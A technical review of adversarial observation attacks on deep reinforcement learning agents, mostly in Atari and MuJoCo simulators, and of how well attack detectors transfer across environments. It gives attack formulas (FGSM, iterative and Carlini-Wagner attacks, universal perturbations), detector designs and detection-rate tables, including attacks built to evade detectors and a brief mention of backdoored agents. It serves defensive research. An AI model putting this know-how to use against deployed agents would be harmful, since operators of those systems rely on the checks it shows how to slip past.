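# Detecting adversarial observation attacks on reinforcement learning agents, and whether the detectors transfer across environments

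## What is an observation attack, and what counts as detecting one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Its applications include video games, robot control, driving, and the management of power grids and communication networks. The agent acts on what it observes, so anyone who can alter its observations can influence what it does. In an observation attack, an attacker changes the agent's input, but not the world itself, to try to make the agent act badly.

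Researchers have built detectors for such attacks since 2017 and evaluated them mostly on Atari games, simple image tasks and simulated robots. It is much less certain how well a detector transfers to another game, another kind of input or a working system such as a mobile network. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that many defences work in controlled experiments but do not transfer to real-world settings, and that there is still no unified standard for evaluating them.

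### The decision loop and the false observation

At each step, the environment is in some state, which is the full description of the situation. The agent receives an observation of that state, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The policy is the function that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In this report it is always a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). In the Atari game Pong, the state includes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles, the observation is typically the last four screen images, and the final score runs from −21 to +21.

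*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the attack as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, which adds to the loop an adversary ν that replaces the true state s with a false one, ν(s). The agent draws its action from its policy π(a | ν(s)), while the environment computes the next state from the true s. The paper gives the example of a car that navigates by GPS. A shift in the reported position does not move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong place and may hit a wall.

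A set B(s) limits what the adversary may show the agent in state s, usually to states close to s, such as those within a sensor's margin of error. Given a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst possible adversary then satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

The minimum is over the false observation ŝ, while the transition probabilities p and the reward R depend on the true state s. In a three-state example, Zhang and colleagues showed that a policy that is optimal without an attack can get no reward when attacked, while a policy that picks actions at random still gets some. They also proved that the damage is at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities at s and at any observation in B(s).

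The attacker can therefore do harm only through the agent's choice of action. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same point to distinguish observation attacks from attacks on the environment's dynamics, such as a change in the speed of surrounding cars. A dynamics attack at a single step affects everything that follows, whereas a false observation affects what follows only if it changes the agent's decision at that step.

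### The size of the change and how attackers compute it

Most evaluations define B(s) by a perturbation bound, ε, which is the most the attacker may change any input value, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so a bound of 0.01 allows a change of about two and a half grey levels per pixel. Some attacks limit the total change instead, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels heavily.

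The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), is the cheapest of the standard attacks. Let J be a loss that grows as the network moves away from the action it currently prefers. The attacker computes the gradient of J with respect to the input x and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises J:

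x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

The iterated form, known as the basic iterative method or projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size α and clips the result to within ε of the original after each one: xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ))). Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest change that succeeds by minimising c · J(x′) + ‖x′ − x‖², where J is now a cost that falls as the network moves towards a wrong action and c weights success against size. According to Schott and colleagues, FGSM takes one forward and backward pass through the network, the iterated form takes tens to hundreds, and Carlini and Wagner's attack takes thousands or more.

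An attacker can also compute the perturbation in advance. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul and Marchal (2021) recorded one episode, computed a single "universal" perturbation from it, and added that perturbation to every later observation. For one Pong agent, the preparation took about 36 seconds, and adding the perturbation to an observation took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for FGSM. At ε = 0.01, the agent's score fell from +21 to −21.

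Huang, Papernot and colleagues gave the first demonstration on trained game-playing policies in February 2017, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They applied FGSM to agents they had trained on four Atari games with three different algorithms. (An earlier technical report had dealt with an attacker who interferes with training, and Kos and Song published similar findings at about the same time.) In many cases a per-pixel bound of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. When Huang and colleagues limited the total change instead, the best perturbation for one Pong frame added a fake ball below the real one. Attacks also work outside Atari. Tekgul and Marchal successfully attacked simulated walking robots in 2021, though with a bound of about 0.2, and the updated survey by Schott and colleagues describes a 2025 attack designed for agents with continuous actions.

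Such small changes suffice partly because the network has so many inputs. In a linear score, for example, the network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the products shift the same way. Four images of 84 × 84 pixels make 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 inputs. With ε = 0.01 and an average weight of 0.01 (ignoring signs), the score shifts by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 2.8. For a controller that reads 8 numbers, with the same weights and ε, the score shifts by 0.0008. Random noise of equal size typically shifts the score for the 28,224 inputs by only about 0.017, because most of the changes cancel out. Tekgul and Marchal found that random noise caused no significant drop in the agents' scores that their attacks destroyed.

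The arithmetic is only a rough guide. It holds the weights fixed, but networks with many inputs normally start training with smaller weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, before training, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs. By that rule, the gap between 8 and 28,224 inputs is about 59-fold, not 3,528-fold. Real networks are also not linear along the attack direction, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports more non-linearity there than in a random direction. Still, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports the trend. Adversarial examples became easier to construct as input dimension rose, across many image datasets and network designs, although the cause remains open. These results on image classifiers make it likely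 that an agent with a handful of inputs needs a larger perturbation, but such an agent may also rely heavily on one input, in which case the average weight is a poor guide to its vulnerability.

### Detection and robust training

The two broad ways to defend the agent are robust training and detection. Robust training changes the policy so that a bounded perturbation has little effect on its actions. The defender may train on attacked observations or, as Zhang and colleagues did, add a penalty for differences between the action probabilities at s and at nearby observations. Detection can leave the policy unchanged. A detector computes a score for each observation or episode and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

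Robust training lets the agent keep acting during an attack, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also improved performance without an attack in several environments. However, it tends to stop working near the perturbation bound used in training. Tekgul and Marchal tested Pong agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained with ε = 1/255. The agents kept a perfect score under every attack at ε = 0.01 but lost heavily under every attack at ε = 0.02. Wu and colleagues found no universal solution among the defences they reviewed in 2025. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) conclude that defenders should at least try to detect attacks, since full robustness may be out of reach.

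After a detector raises an alarm, the agent still needs a way to respond. Skipping the suspect observation works only where the agent does not need to act on it. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) let the agent act on a predicted image instead of the observed one. Tekgul and Marchal suspended the game, which is reasonable in Pong but would be a poor response for a moving car. They counted a suspended game as not lost, so their detector brought the rate of lost Pong games to zero without making the agent play any better under attack.

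Detectors also differ in whether they classify single steps or whole episodes. The detectors of Lin and colleagues and of Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen classify every step, so the agent can respond before it acts. Tekgul and Marchal's detector analyzes the sequence of actions and raises an alarm for the whole episode. In their Pong experiments, it ignored the first 400 steps while its statistics settled, then looked for deviations over windows of 200 steps. Such a detector can find a pattern that no single step reveals, but the first part of the attack happens before it can raise an alarm.

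### How to score a detector

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of clean cases that raise one. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. All three depend on the threshold, which the defender can set from a clean run, a period known to be free of attack. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, for instance, record the mean and standard deviation of their score over a clean run and flag any observation whose score lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the mean. They choose that number to give a false positive rate of, say, 1%.

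AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a random attacked case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC can overstate the usefulness of a detector that does well only at high false positive rates. In the game Robotank, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen compared their method with an older one from image classification. Under several attacks, the older method came close to theirs at high false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 91% of FGSM attacks but only 3% of Carlini and Wagner attacks, while their method caught more than 99% of the former and 71% of the latter.

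Even a false alarm rate of 1% per step may be too high. An Atari agent that chooses an action 15 times a second would face about nine false alarms a minute. Per-step rates also can't be compared with per-episode rates. At 1% per step, a clean episode of 1,000 steps produces ten false alarms on average.

Another weakness of precision is that it depends on how common attacks are. Lin and colleagues attacked half of all time steps. At that rate, a detector that catches 90% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate would be correct in about 99% of its alarms. If the attacker altered one step in a thousand, only about 8% of its alarms would be correct. High precision on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence of high precision in a system where attacks are rare.

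Evaluators must also decide what counts as an attack. Lin and colleagues counted only perturbations that changed the agent's action, because including failed attempts could make detection look unreasonably good. This fits the formal model, in which a false observation does no harm if the action stays the same. But excluding failed attempts can also make detection look too good. Their detector measures how far the action probabilities for the observed image differ from those for a predicted one, and perturbations that change the action are likely to produce the largest differences. Failed attempts also matter to a defender because they show that somebody has access to the input. A comparison between two detectors therefore means little if one reports recall over successful attacks and the other reports recall over all attempts.

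### What the attacker knows and controls

The standard attacks require gradients, and computing those exactly requires the policy's weights. An attacker with access to the weights is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. Huang and colleagues showed that black-box attacks can work by training a separate policy on the same game, computing perturbations for it, and using them against the target. The attack was weaker, especially when the two policies came from different training algorithms, but it still lowered scores significantly in most games. Lin and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the policy's weights but is unaware of the detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows about both the weights and the detector, is a harder test of detection.

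Besides knowing about the agent, an attacker needs access to its input, and the point of access affects how large a perturbation must be. The perturbations of 0.001 that halved Atari scores are smaller than one grey level and are lost when software stores the image in 8 bits. To use them, an attacker would have to alter the numbers that enter the network, after they have been converted from the screen image. Someone who can only tamper with a camera or a transmitted picture needs a larger change. The attacker also has limited time. Tekgul and Marchal's Pong agents ran at 60 frames a second, which left about 16 milliseconds to compute and insert a perturbation, while one earlier attack needed more than five seconds.

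The least obvious requirement is access to the agent's memory. An Atari agent usually chooses an action from four frames, three of which are already in its memory when the newest arrives. FGSM computes a perturbation for all four together, so the attacker has to overwrite frames the agent has already stored. Tekgul and Marchal consider this unrealistic, since anyone with such access could replace the memory and would not need a subtle perturbation. Their attacker can read the agent's memory but not change it. Their universal perturbations meet that condition because they alter each frame as it arrives, before the agent stores it.

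## Which environments are detectors tested in, and what do those environments share?

An experimenter who attacks a game agent on their own computer has access to the policy's weights and the network's inputs, and has as much time as the attack needs. Most published tests of detectors took place under these conditions, in a small set of games and simulators.

### Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, runs games for the Atari 2600 console in an emulator and lets a program play them. Lin and colleagues tested their detector on Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, ChopperCommand and MsPacman. Tekgul and Marchal used Pong, Breakout and Freeway, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used Riverraid, RoadRunner, Alien, Seaquest, Boxing, Pong and Robotank. Together, the three studies cover eleven of the more than fifty available games, and only Pong appears in all three. Even the Pong results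 are hard to compare, because the studies used different attacks and counted detections differently.

Detection accuracy depends on the game. Tekgul and Marchal's detector made no errors in Pong but did worse in Breakout, where an attacked agent often loses before it has taken enough actions for the detector to identify the attack.

Atari agents choose from a short list of actions, between 3 and 18 in the games Lin and colleagues used. Most agents in these studies learned with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the return from each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used a variant called double DQN. Tekgul and Marchal also trained agents with A2C and PPO, two algorithms that adjust the action probabilities directly.

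### Robots, drones and other controllers

The physics simulator MuJoCo is the usual choice for continuous actions. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) tested a detector on five of its robots, from the one-legged Hopper to the Humanoid. These agents receive numbers such as joint angles and velocities rather than images, 11 of them for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid, and set between 3 and 17 joint forces. Tekgul and Marchal attacked two of the same robots but tested their detector only on the games.

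*Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) uses a simulated drone flying through an obstacle course. The drone's input is its position and a depth image, in which each pixel gives a distance. Its policy sets the forward speed and the turning rate. The paper's attack cut the share of courses it completed from 97% to 35%. The paper also describes a 2018 detector by Xiang and colleagues for a robot's path-finding task. That detector estimated the probability of an attack from five features of the task, with a precision of about 70%.

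Two other studies used agents that read a list of measurements. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) attacked an agent that manages electricity consumption, then checked whether a statistical test could tell the attacked observations from clean ones. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) used LunarLander, in which the agent lands a small spacecraft by choosing among four actions. The benchmark covers faults and changed conditions.

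Several of these papers cite self-driving cars as a reason to worry about attacks, but none tested a detector in a driving simulator. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen also mention automated trading and healthcare, but their evidence comes from seven Atari games.

For continuous actions, most of the studies used DDPG, TD3 or SAC. These algorithms train one network to act and at least one other to estimate the value of its actions. The environments range from 8 input values to more than 28,000:

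| Study | Year | Environment | Input | Actions | Learning algorithm | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 2017 | Five Atari games | Four grey images of 84 × 84 pixels | Discrete, 3 to 18 | DQN | FGSM, basic iterative method, Carlini and Wagner; ε = 0.003 |
| Tekgul and Marchal | 2021 | Three Atari games | Four grey images of 84 × 84 pixels | Discrete | DQN, A2C, PPO | FGSM and four attacks that reuse one perturbation; ε = 0.01, also 0.02 in Pong |
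| Xiong and colleagues | 2022 | Five MuJoCo robots | 11 to 376 numbers | Continuous, 3 to 17 values | TD3, PPO | Four, including a trained attacker; ε = 0.075 to 0.15 |
| Hickling and colleagues | 2022 | Simulated drone course | Depth image and position | Continuous, 2 values | DDPG | Basic iterative method |
| Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen | 2023 | Seven Atari games | Game images | Discrete | Double DQN | FGSM, two momentum variants, DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner, elastic net |
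| *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* | 2024 | Power-system control | Measurements | Continuous | SAC | Projected gradient descent with a separate ε for each input |
| Mittag and colleagues | 2026 | LunarLander | 8 numbers | Discrete, 4 | DQN | Nine kinds of fault and changed condition |

### Simple image tasks

Simple image tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, are common in research on attacks against image classifiers. Schott and colleagues note that researchers first developed detectors for such classifiers and later adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. Detector research in reinforcement learning did not adopt the image tasks, although a digit task for agents exists. *Automatic tuning of hyper-parameters of reinforcement learning algorithms using Bayesian optimization* (2021) reports results on a version of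 MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of digits, in which the agent's action is naming the digit. No published work appears to test attack detectors on this task.

The MNIST task would also be a weak test because it is a bandit, so the agent's choices don't affect what it sees next. Detectors that predict the next observation or look for odd sequences of actions rely on links between steps, which this task lacks. A small grid world drawn as an image would keep the sequence of decisions and still need little compute, but none of the detectors above was tested on one.

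### From the Atari screen to the network

The Atari agents do not see the screen as a player would. Software first reduces it to a smaller input, and most studies follow the same steps:

1. The emulator draws a colour frame of 210 × 160 pixels, 60 times a second. With three colour values per pixel, a frame holds 100,800 numbers from 0 to 255.
2. The software converts the frame to greyscale, which leaves 33,600 numbers.
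3. It shrinks the frame to 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers.
4. It divides each number by 255, so that all of them lie between 0 and 1.
5. It stacks the new image with the three before it, which gives 28,224 numbers. In the usual implementation the images are one decision apart, so the stack covers about a fifth of a second and shows which way the ball is moving.
6. The network chooses an action, and the emulator repeats it for four frames. The agent therefore makes 15 decisions a second.

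Attacks usually add the perturbation after step 4, or after step 5 if they alter the whole stack of frames, as FGSM does. Tekgul and Marchal state that they added theirs to the resized greyscale frames.

An attacker who could alter only the screen would be limited to whole grey levels. They would also have to change neighbouring pixels together, because each pixel of the small image combines nearly five pixels of the original.

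The point of entry also makes the defender's position rather artificial. A defender who trusted the original screen could repeat steps 2 to 5 and compare the result with what the network received, and any difference would reveal the attack. The defender needs a statistical detector when there is no trustworthy copy of the screen, for example because the attacker controls the camera or the link that carries the picture. But that attacker would act before the preprocessing. An attacker who can change the numbers after preprocessing has probably broken into the agent's computer, and might be able to change the actions directly.

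### What the environments have in common

Lin and colleagues chose games because existing algorithms can easily attack a game's input, whereas applying an attack at every time step is difficult in the physical world. They left robot manipulation and planning to future work, and doubted that iterative attacks would be fast enough against a robot operating in real time.

With this direct digital access, the perturbation reaches the network exactly as the attacker computed it. A camera would add noise and changes of light and angle, so a physical attacker would need a larger perturbation. Detection could become easier, because a larger perturbation should be more noticeable, or harder, because clean observations would also vary more.

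Atari games are also close to deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point lead to nearly the same screens. Tekgul and Marchal call them "controlled" environments, in which future states are predictable and one episode looks much like another. This makes it easier to predict the next frame and to learn what a normal episode looks like. MuJoCo is similar, since it uses fixed equations to compute the next state from the current state and action. Lin and colleagues expected their method to work in simulators and in controlled settings such as indoor robotics, where a model can predict the next frame accurately. They considered the open physical world much harder because appearances vary widely and the immediate future is uncertain.

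Predictability also helps some attackers. One attack that Tekgul and Marchal tested averages the gradients over the first states of an episode and reuses the result. They suspected that it depended on successive frames being alike, so they tried it on an image classifier with ImageNet, a large collection of unrelated photographs. It fooled the classifier on at most 30% of the images, while the published figure for the universal perturbation method behind their other attacks is 78%. Less regular environments might therefore weaken certain attacks as well as certain detectors.

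A simulator can also supply as many clean (unattacked) runs as the defender wants. Lin and colleagues trained their prediction model on a million frames per game, about 18.5 hours of play at 15 frames a second. For Pong, Tekgul and Marchal used 12 clean episodes to learn the agent's normal behaviour and another 24 to set the threshold. Xiong and colleagues trained their detector only on observations from clean runs. In each case the experimenters knew the runs were clean because nobody else had access to the simulator. The operator of a working system would have to assume this, and if an attacker were already present during those runs, the detector would learn to treat the attack as part of normal behaviour.

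Those clean runs come from a single agent. The policies in these studies had finished training and did not change during the test. Lin and colleagues, for example, used only agents that had reached at least 80% of the maximum reward in their last ten training iterations. With a fixed policy, the defender can fit the detector once. As Mittag and colleagues point out, an agent's actions help determine its future inputs, so a retrained agent may visit different states even in the same environment. Observations that were unusual for the old policy could be routine for the new one, and the defender would need new clean runs.

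The experimenters also know when each attack happens. Lin and colleagues attacked half of all steps at random, and in another test they attacked in blocks of 200 frames. Xiong and colleagues simulated an attacker that struck only when the agent's expected future reward was low, as when a running robot is about to fall. Because every observation in both studies has a correct label, researchers can calculate true and false positive rates. Labels can also help tune the detector. Tekgul and Marchal searched for the settings that gave the best F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, in each game. This tuning requires examples of attacked episodes, which a defender facing an unfamiliar attacker may not have.

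Failure also does little harm in a simulator, because the experimenter can reset it after a lost game or a robot's fall. Researchers can let the agent fail repeatedly to measure an attack's effect, and a detector can miss the beginning of an attack without serious consequences. Xiong and colleagues, who took the risk of failure more seriously than most, warned that gathering attacked observations on a real robot could damage it. They instead calculated those observations from recordings of clean runs. This was possible for two of their four attacks, which need only the policy or an estimate of an action's value. For the other two, the attacker has to learn or plan against the running system.

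The last shared feature, found mainly in image environments, is that every input has the same unit and range. A single ε therefore means the same thing for every pixel, and a detector can compare errors in different pixels without converting them. Hopper's 11 inputs mix a height, angles and velocities, yet Xiong and colleagues used one ε for all of a robot's inputs. The power-system study used projected gradient descent because it allows a different ε for each feature, and measured how well the attack was hidden partly by how much each feature changed from one observation to the next. For the selected attack, 97.6% of those changes lay within the original range. When inputs have different units and ranges, the defender has to decide separately for each one what counts as a small change.

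### Developments since 2025

The range of test environments has widened more for attacks than for detectors. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests its attack on Atari games, the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite and Google's football simulator. These tasks are more varied, but they still run in simulators with direct access to the input. Even an attacker who knows nothing about the policy's internals may practise in an unattacked copy of the environment.

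In 2024 Schott and colleagues named only three detectors built for reinforcement learning agents, two tested on Atari games and one on the simulated drone. Their list omits the detectors of Tekgul and Marchal and of Xiong and colleagues. In their 2025 survey, Wu and colleagues treat detection as one of several classes of defence, and list driving, manufacturing and healthcare as fields where security matters. Apart from work on mobile networks, more recent detection studies have mostly continued to use games and small control tasks, or have been theoretical.

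*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), for example, tested a detector on seven games, some from Atari and some with several players. It studies a related threat, the backdoor, in which an attacker tampers with training so that the agent misbehaves when it meets a certain trigger. In the Atari games the trigger is a pattern of pixels added to the observation, so the detection problem is similar to that of observation attacks. In the multi-player games the trigger is something an opponent does, and the agent sees the true state, so this is not an observation attack. The defender again has a clean environment in which to record normal behaviour.

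*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its detector still works reliably when an attacker between the agent and the environment attacks intermittently. The proof does not rely on the details of any one game, but it applies to a real system only to the extent that its assumptions describe that system.

The assumption that the attacker has digital access has changed least. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams of agents in which the attacker can reach only some, chosen at random, and argues that small, bounded changes to their observations match sensor interference in deployed systems better than stronger attacks do. But its attacker still intercepts the sensor data before the policy receives it, sees the global state and knows which algorithms the agents use.

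## Do detectors built for image classifiers work on reinforcement learning agents?

An Atari agent's network resembles an image classifier. It takes in images and outputs a number for each possible action, while a classifier outputs one for each label. Researchers can therefore apply a detector designed for photographs to a game agent with few changes. Several have done so, mostly to provide a baseline for a new detector or attack. These detectors catch many FGSM perturbations on agents but far fewer perturbations from stronger attacks.

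### How the detectors score an image

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2017, runs the network once on the image as received and once on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer grey levels or a slight blur. The score is the difference between the two outputs:

score(x) = ‖F(x) − F(squeeze(x))‖₁

Here F(x) is the list of output probabilities, and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. An adversarial perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so simplifying the image should destroy its effect and change the output. A clean image should give about the same output before and after simplification.

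An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress clean images and rebuild them. It should rebuild attacked images less well, so the detector uses the reconstruction error, ‖x − AE(x)‖², as its score. Very small perturbations are hard to detect this way. At ε = 0.003, the bound that Lin and colleagues used, a perturbation unrelated to the autoencoder's own errors adds at most 0.000009 to the mean squared error, which is less than the 0.000015 error of an autoencoder that misses every pixel by one grey level. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) applies autoencoders to the network's hidden layers instead, and reports that the deepest layers best separate attacked images from clean ones.

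Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally only during training. The dropout detector of Feinman and colleagues (2017) leaves it on, runs the same image through the network L times and measures how much the outputs vary:

U(x) = (1/L) Σᵣ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖(1/L) Σᵣ Fᵣ(x)‖²

This is the sum of the variances of the outputs, which is zero if every run gives the same result. The hope is that turning off different units changes the label of an attacked image but not that of a clean one.

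The odds-ratio test comes from *The Odds are Odd* by Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019). It adds random noise η to the image and measures how far the network's preference shifts from the label it chose, y, towards another label, z. With f for the network's raw outputs, the statistic is

g(z) = average over η of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)].

The detector standardises each g(z) using the mean and standard deviation from clean images for the same pair of labels (actions, in an agent's case), and raises an alarm if any result is too large. The reasoning is that an attack moves the image to an unusual point where the classifier chooses the wrong label, and that adding noise tends to move the image back towards the right one.

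Two newer detectors are more complex. One is Layer Regression, from *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025). It relies on the observation that an attack makes a small change to the input and a large one to the output, so it should disturb late layers more than early ones. Layer Regression trains a small extra network on clean images to predict the values in the second-to-last layer from those in earlier layers, and its score is the mean squared error of that prediction. The choice of earlier layers is a compromise, because the first layer predicts the last ones poorly, while the attack also disturbs layers near the output. For ResNet-50, a classifier with 50 layers, Mumcu and Yilmaz combined the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers.

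Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Data by Probing Multiple Perturbations Using Expected Perturbation Score*, use a diffusion model, a network that has learned what natural images look like by learning to remove noise from them. Their detector, EPS-AD, adds different amounts of noise t to an image and uses the model to estimate the direction in which each noisy copy would become more probable. It then averages these directions:

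S(x) = average over t of ∇ₓ log pₜ(x)

The average is needed because the values for clean and attacked images overlap heavily at any single noise level. EPS-AD then measures the distance between S(x) and the same quantity for a set of clean images, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. In practice, EPS-AD flags an image whose S(x) has a low average similarity to those of the clean images. It outperformed earlier detectors against 12 attacks on two collections of photographs. Mumcu and Yilmaz report that it is slow, and that Layer Regression is orders of magnitude faster than existing defences. Speed matters more for an agent than for most classifiers, because an agent that acts 15 times a second has 67 milliseconds for each decision.

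### From handwritten digits to small photographs

Before anyone had tested these detectors on agents, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed that a detector's results can carry over poorly from one set of images to another. They took ten detectors from seven papers and tested them on MNIST, the digit images, and on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs (32 × 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object. They broke all ten with attacks designed for each detector, but on CIFAR-10 several detectors failed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

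Kernel density estimation showed the largest difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. This detector flags an image when few training images with the same label have similar values in the network's last hidden layer. It detected Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it scored the attacked image as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

In another case, Carlini and Wagner traced a detector's success on MNIST to the blank border around each digit. The detector used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the data. Attacked digits made unusually heavy use of the last patterns, which consisted almost entirely of border pixels. These pixels are nearly always zero in MNIST, but the attack had made them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank border, and there the detector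 found no difference between clean and attacked images.

Detectors trained on examples of attacks also did worse on CIFAR-10. Two of them caught at least 98% of attacked MNIST digits, but on CIFAR-10 the detection rate was 70%, with a false positive rate of 40%. The dropout detector did better on CIFAR-10, catching 95% of attacks compared with 75% on MNIST. A result on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the next, though more complex images do not always make detection harder. Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to test on more than MNIST, to use strong attacks, and to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

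A high detection rate on Atari could partly reflect quirks of its screens, some of which MNIST shares. Most of a Pong screen is a plain background that never changes, much like the blank border around an MNIST digit. Pixel values could also reveal an attack. If the software stores the resized frame in 8 bits, every clean pixel is a whole number of grey levels, while a perturbation of 0.003 is about three quarters of one level. A check for fractional grey levels would then detect an FGSM attack of that size, but it would be useless on a camera or sensor whose readings vary continuously.

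### Results on Atari agents

Lin and colleagues made the first comparison in 2017, testing their frame-prediction detector against feature squeezing, an autoencoder and dropout. They used the default settings for feature squeezing, including a median filter that replaces each pixel with the median of a 2 × 2 neighbourhood. They could not use their existing agents for the dropout detector, so they trained new ones with a dropout rate of 0.2. They then ran each frame through the network 30 times. Their own detector compared favourably with all three across five games and three attacks. They published the results as precision-recall curves, which are hard to compare with later figures.

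More recent results suggest where feature squeezing should work. In 2026, He and colleagues put a median filter in front of four Pong agents. Without an attack, the filter lowered the agents' scores by only one to two points, from between 19.8 and 21 to between 18.2 and 20, even though the ball covers only a pixel or two of the resized frame and a filter could erase it. Under FGSM, the unfiltered agents scored about −20 and the filtered ones about 18. The filter had removed most of the attack's effect, which is what feature squeezing relies on. Against AdvRL-GAN, an attack that uses a generative network to produce its perturbations, the filtered agents scored only 3 to 5. The filtered image still misled the policy much of the time, so comparing outputs before and after filtering would probably miss many of these attacks.

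The odds-ratio test shows a similar gap between attacks. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen ran it on agents for seven games in 2023 and set the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%. The table gives the share of attacked observations it caught:

| Game | FGSM | FGSM with momentum | DeepFool | Elastic net | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riverraid | 68.1% | 77.5% | 39.7% | 12.4% | 3.6% |
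| RoadRunner | 76.7% | 55.4% | 44.7% | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Alien | 88.5% | 92.9% | 61.1% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Seaquest | 40.3% | 58.1% | 23.4% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Boxing | 26.4% | 49.9% | 38.1% | 15.0% | 1.6% |
| Pong | 42.4% | 67.9% | 36.7% | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| Robotank | 91.1% | 77.7% | 60.7% | 5.6% | 3.2% |

The two attacks on the right search for the smallest perturbation that works, and the test caught few of either. In Seaquest it flagged 0.4% of Carlini and Wagner perturbations, a lower rate than the 1% of clean observations it flagged. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's own test, which measures the curvature of the policy's loss, caught between 71% and 99% of the Carlini and Wagner perturbations in the same games.

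One possible reason for the weak results is that game agents often rate several actions almost equally. A clean photograph usually has one right label, and tests of image detectors can leave out the hard cases. Mumcu and Yilmaz, for instance, used only clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly. In Pong, by contrast, the agent's action hardly matters while the ball is moving away, so several actions may have nearly the same estimated value. Random noise, dropout or a blur can then change the preferred action even on a clean frame, so the defender has to set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. These near-ties also mean that an attack designed to make the smallest possible change needs only a tiny one. None of these studies tested this explanation, but a defender could do so by comparing false alarm rates in states with near-ties and states with one clearly preferred action.

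The figures for the two newer detectors come from He and colleagues, who used them in February 2026 to measure how well their new attack avoids detection. They gave each detector 1,000 attacked observations per attack from Pong, Seaquest and Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid of cubes. The detection rates for FGSM and for the new attack were:

| Detector | Attack | Pong | Seaquest | Qbert |
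|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPS-AD | FGSM | 83% | 87% | 79% |
| EPS-AD | New attack | 45% | 43% | 47% |
| Layer Regression | FGSM | 77% | 81% | 80% |
| Layer Regression | New attack | 35% | 39% | 42% |

He and colleagues do not report a false positive rate, so the absolute detection rates are hard to interpret. A detector that raised alarms at random on 45% of observations would also catch 45% of attacks. The comparison between attacks is more informative, provided that each detector kept the same threshold throughout. Both detectors caught the new perturbations roughly half as often as the FGSM ones. Detection rates for seven other attacks were mostly in between, and EPS-AD's ranged from 43% to 74% depending on the attack and the game.

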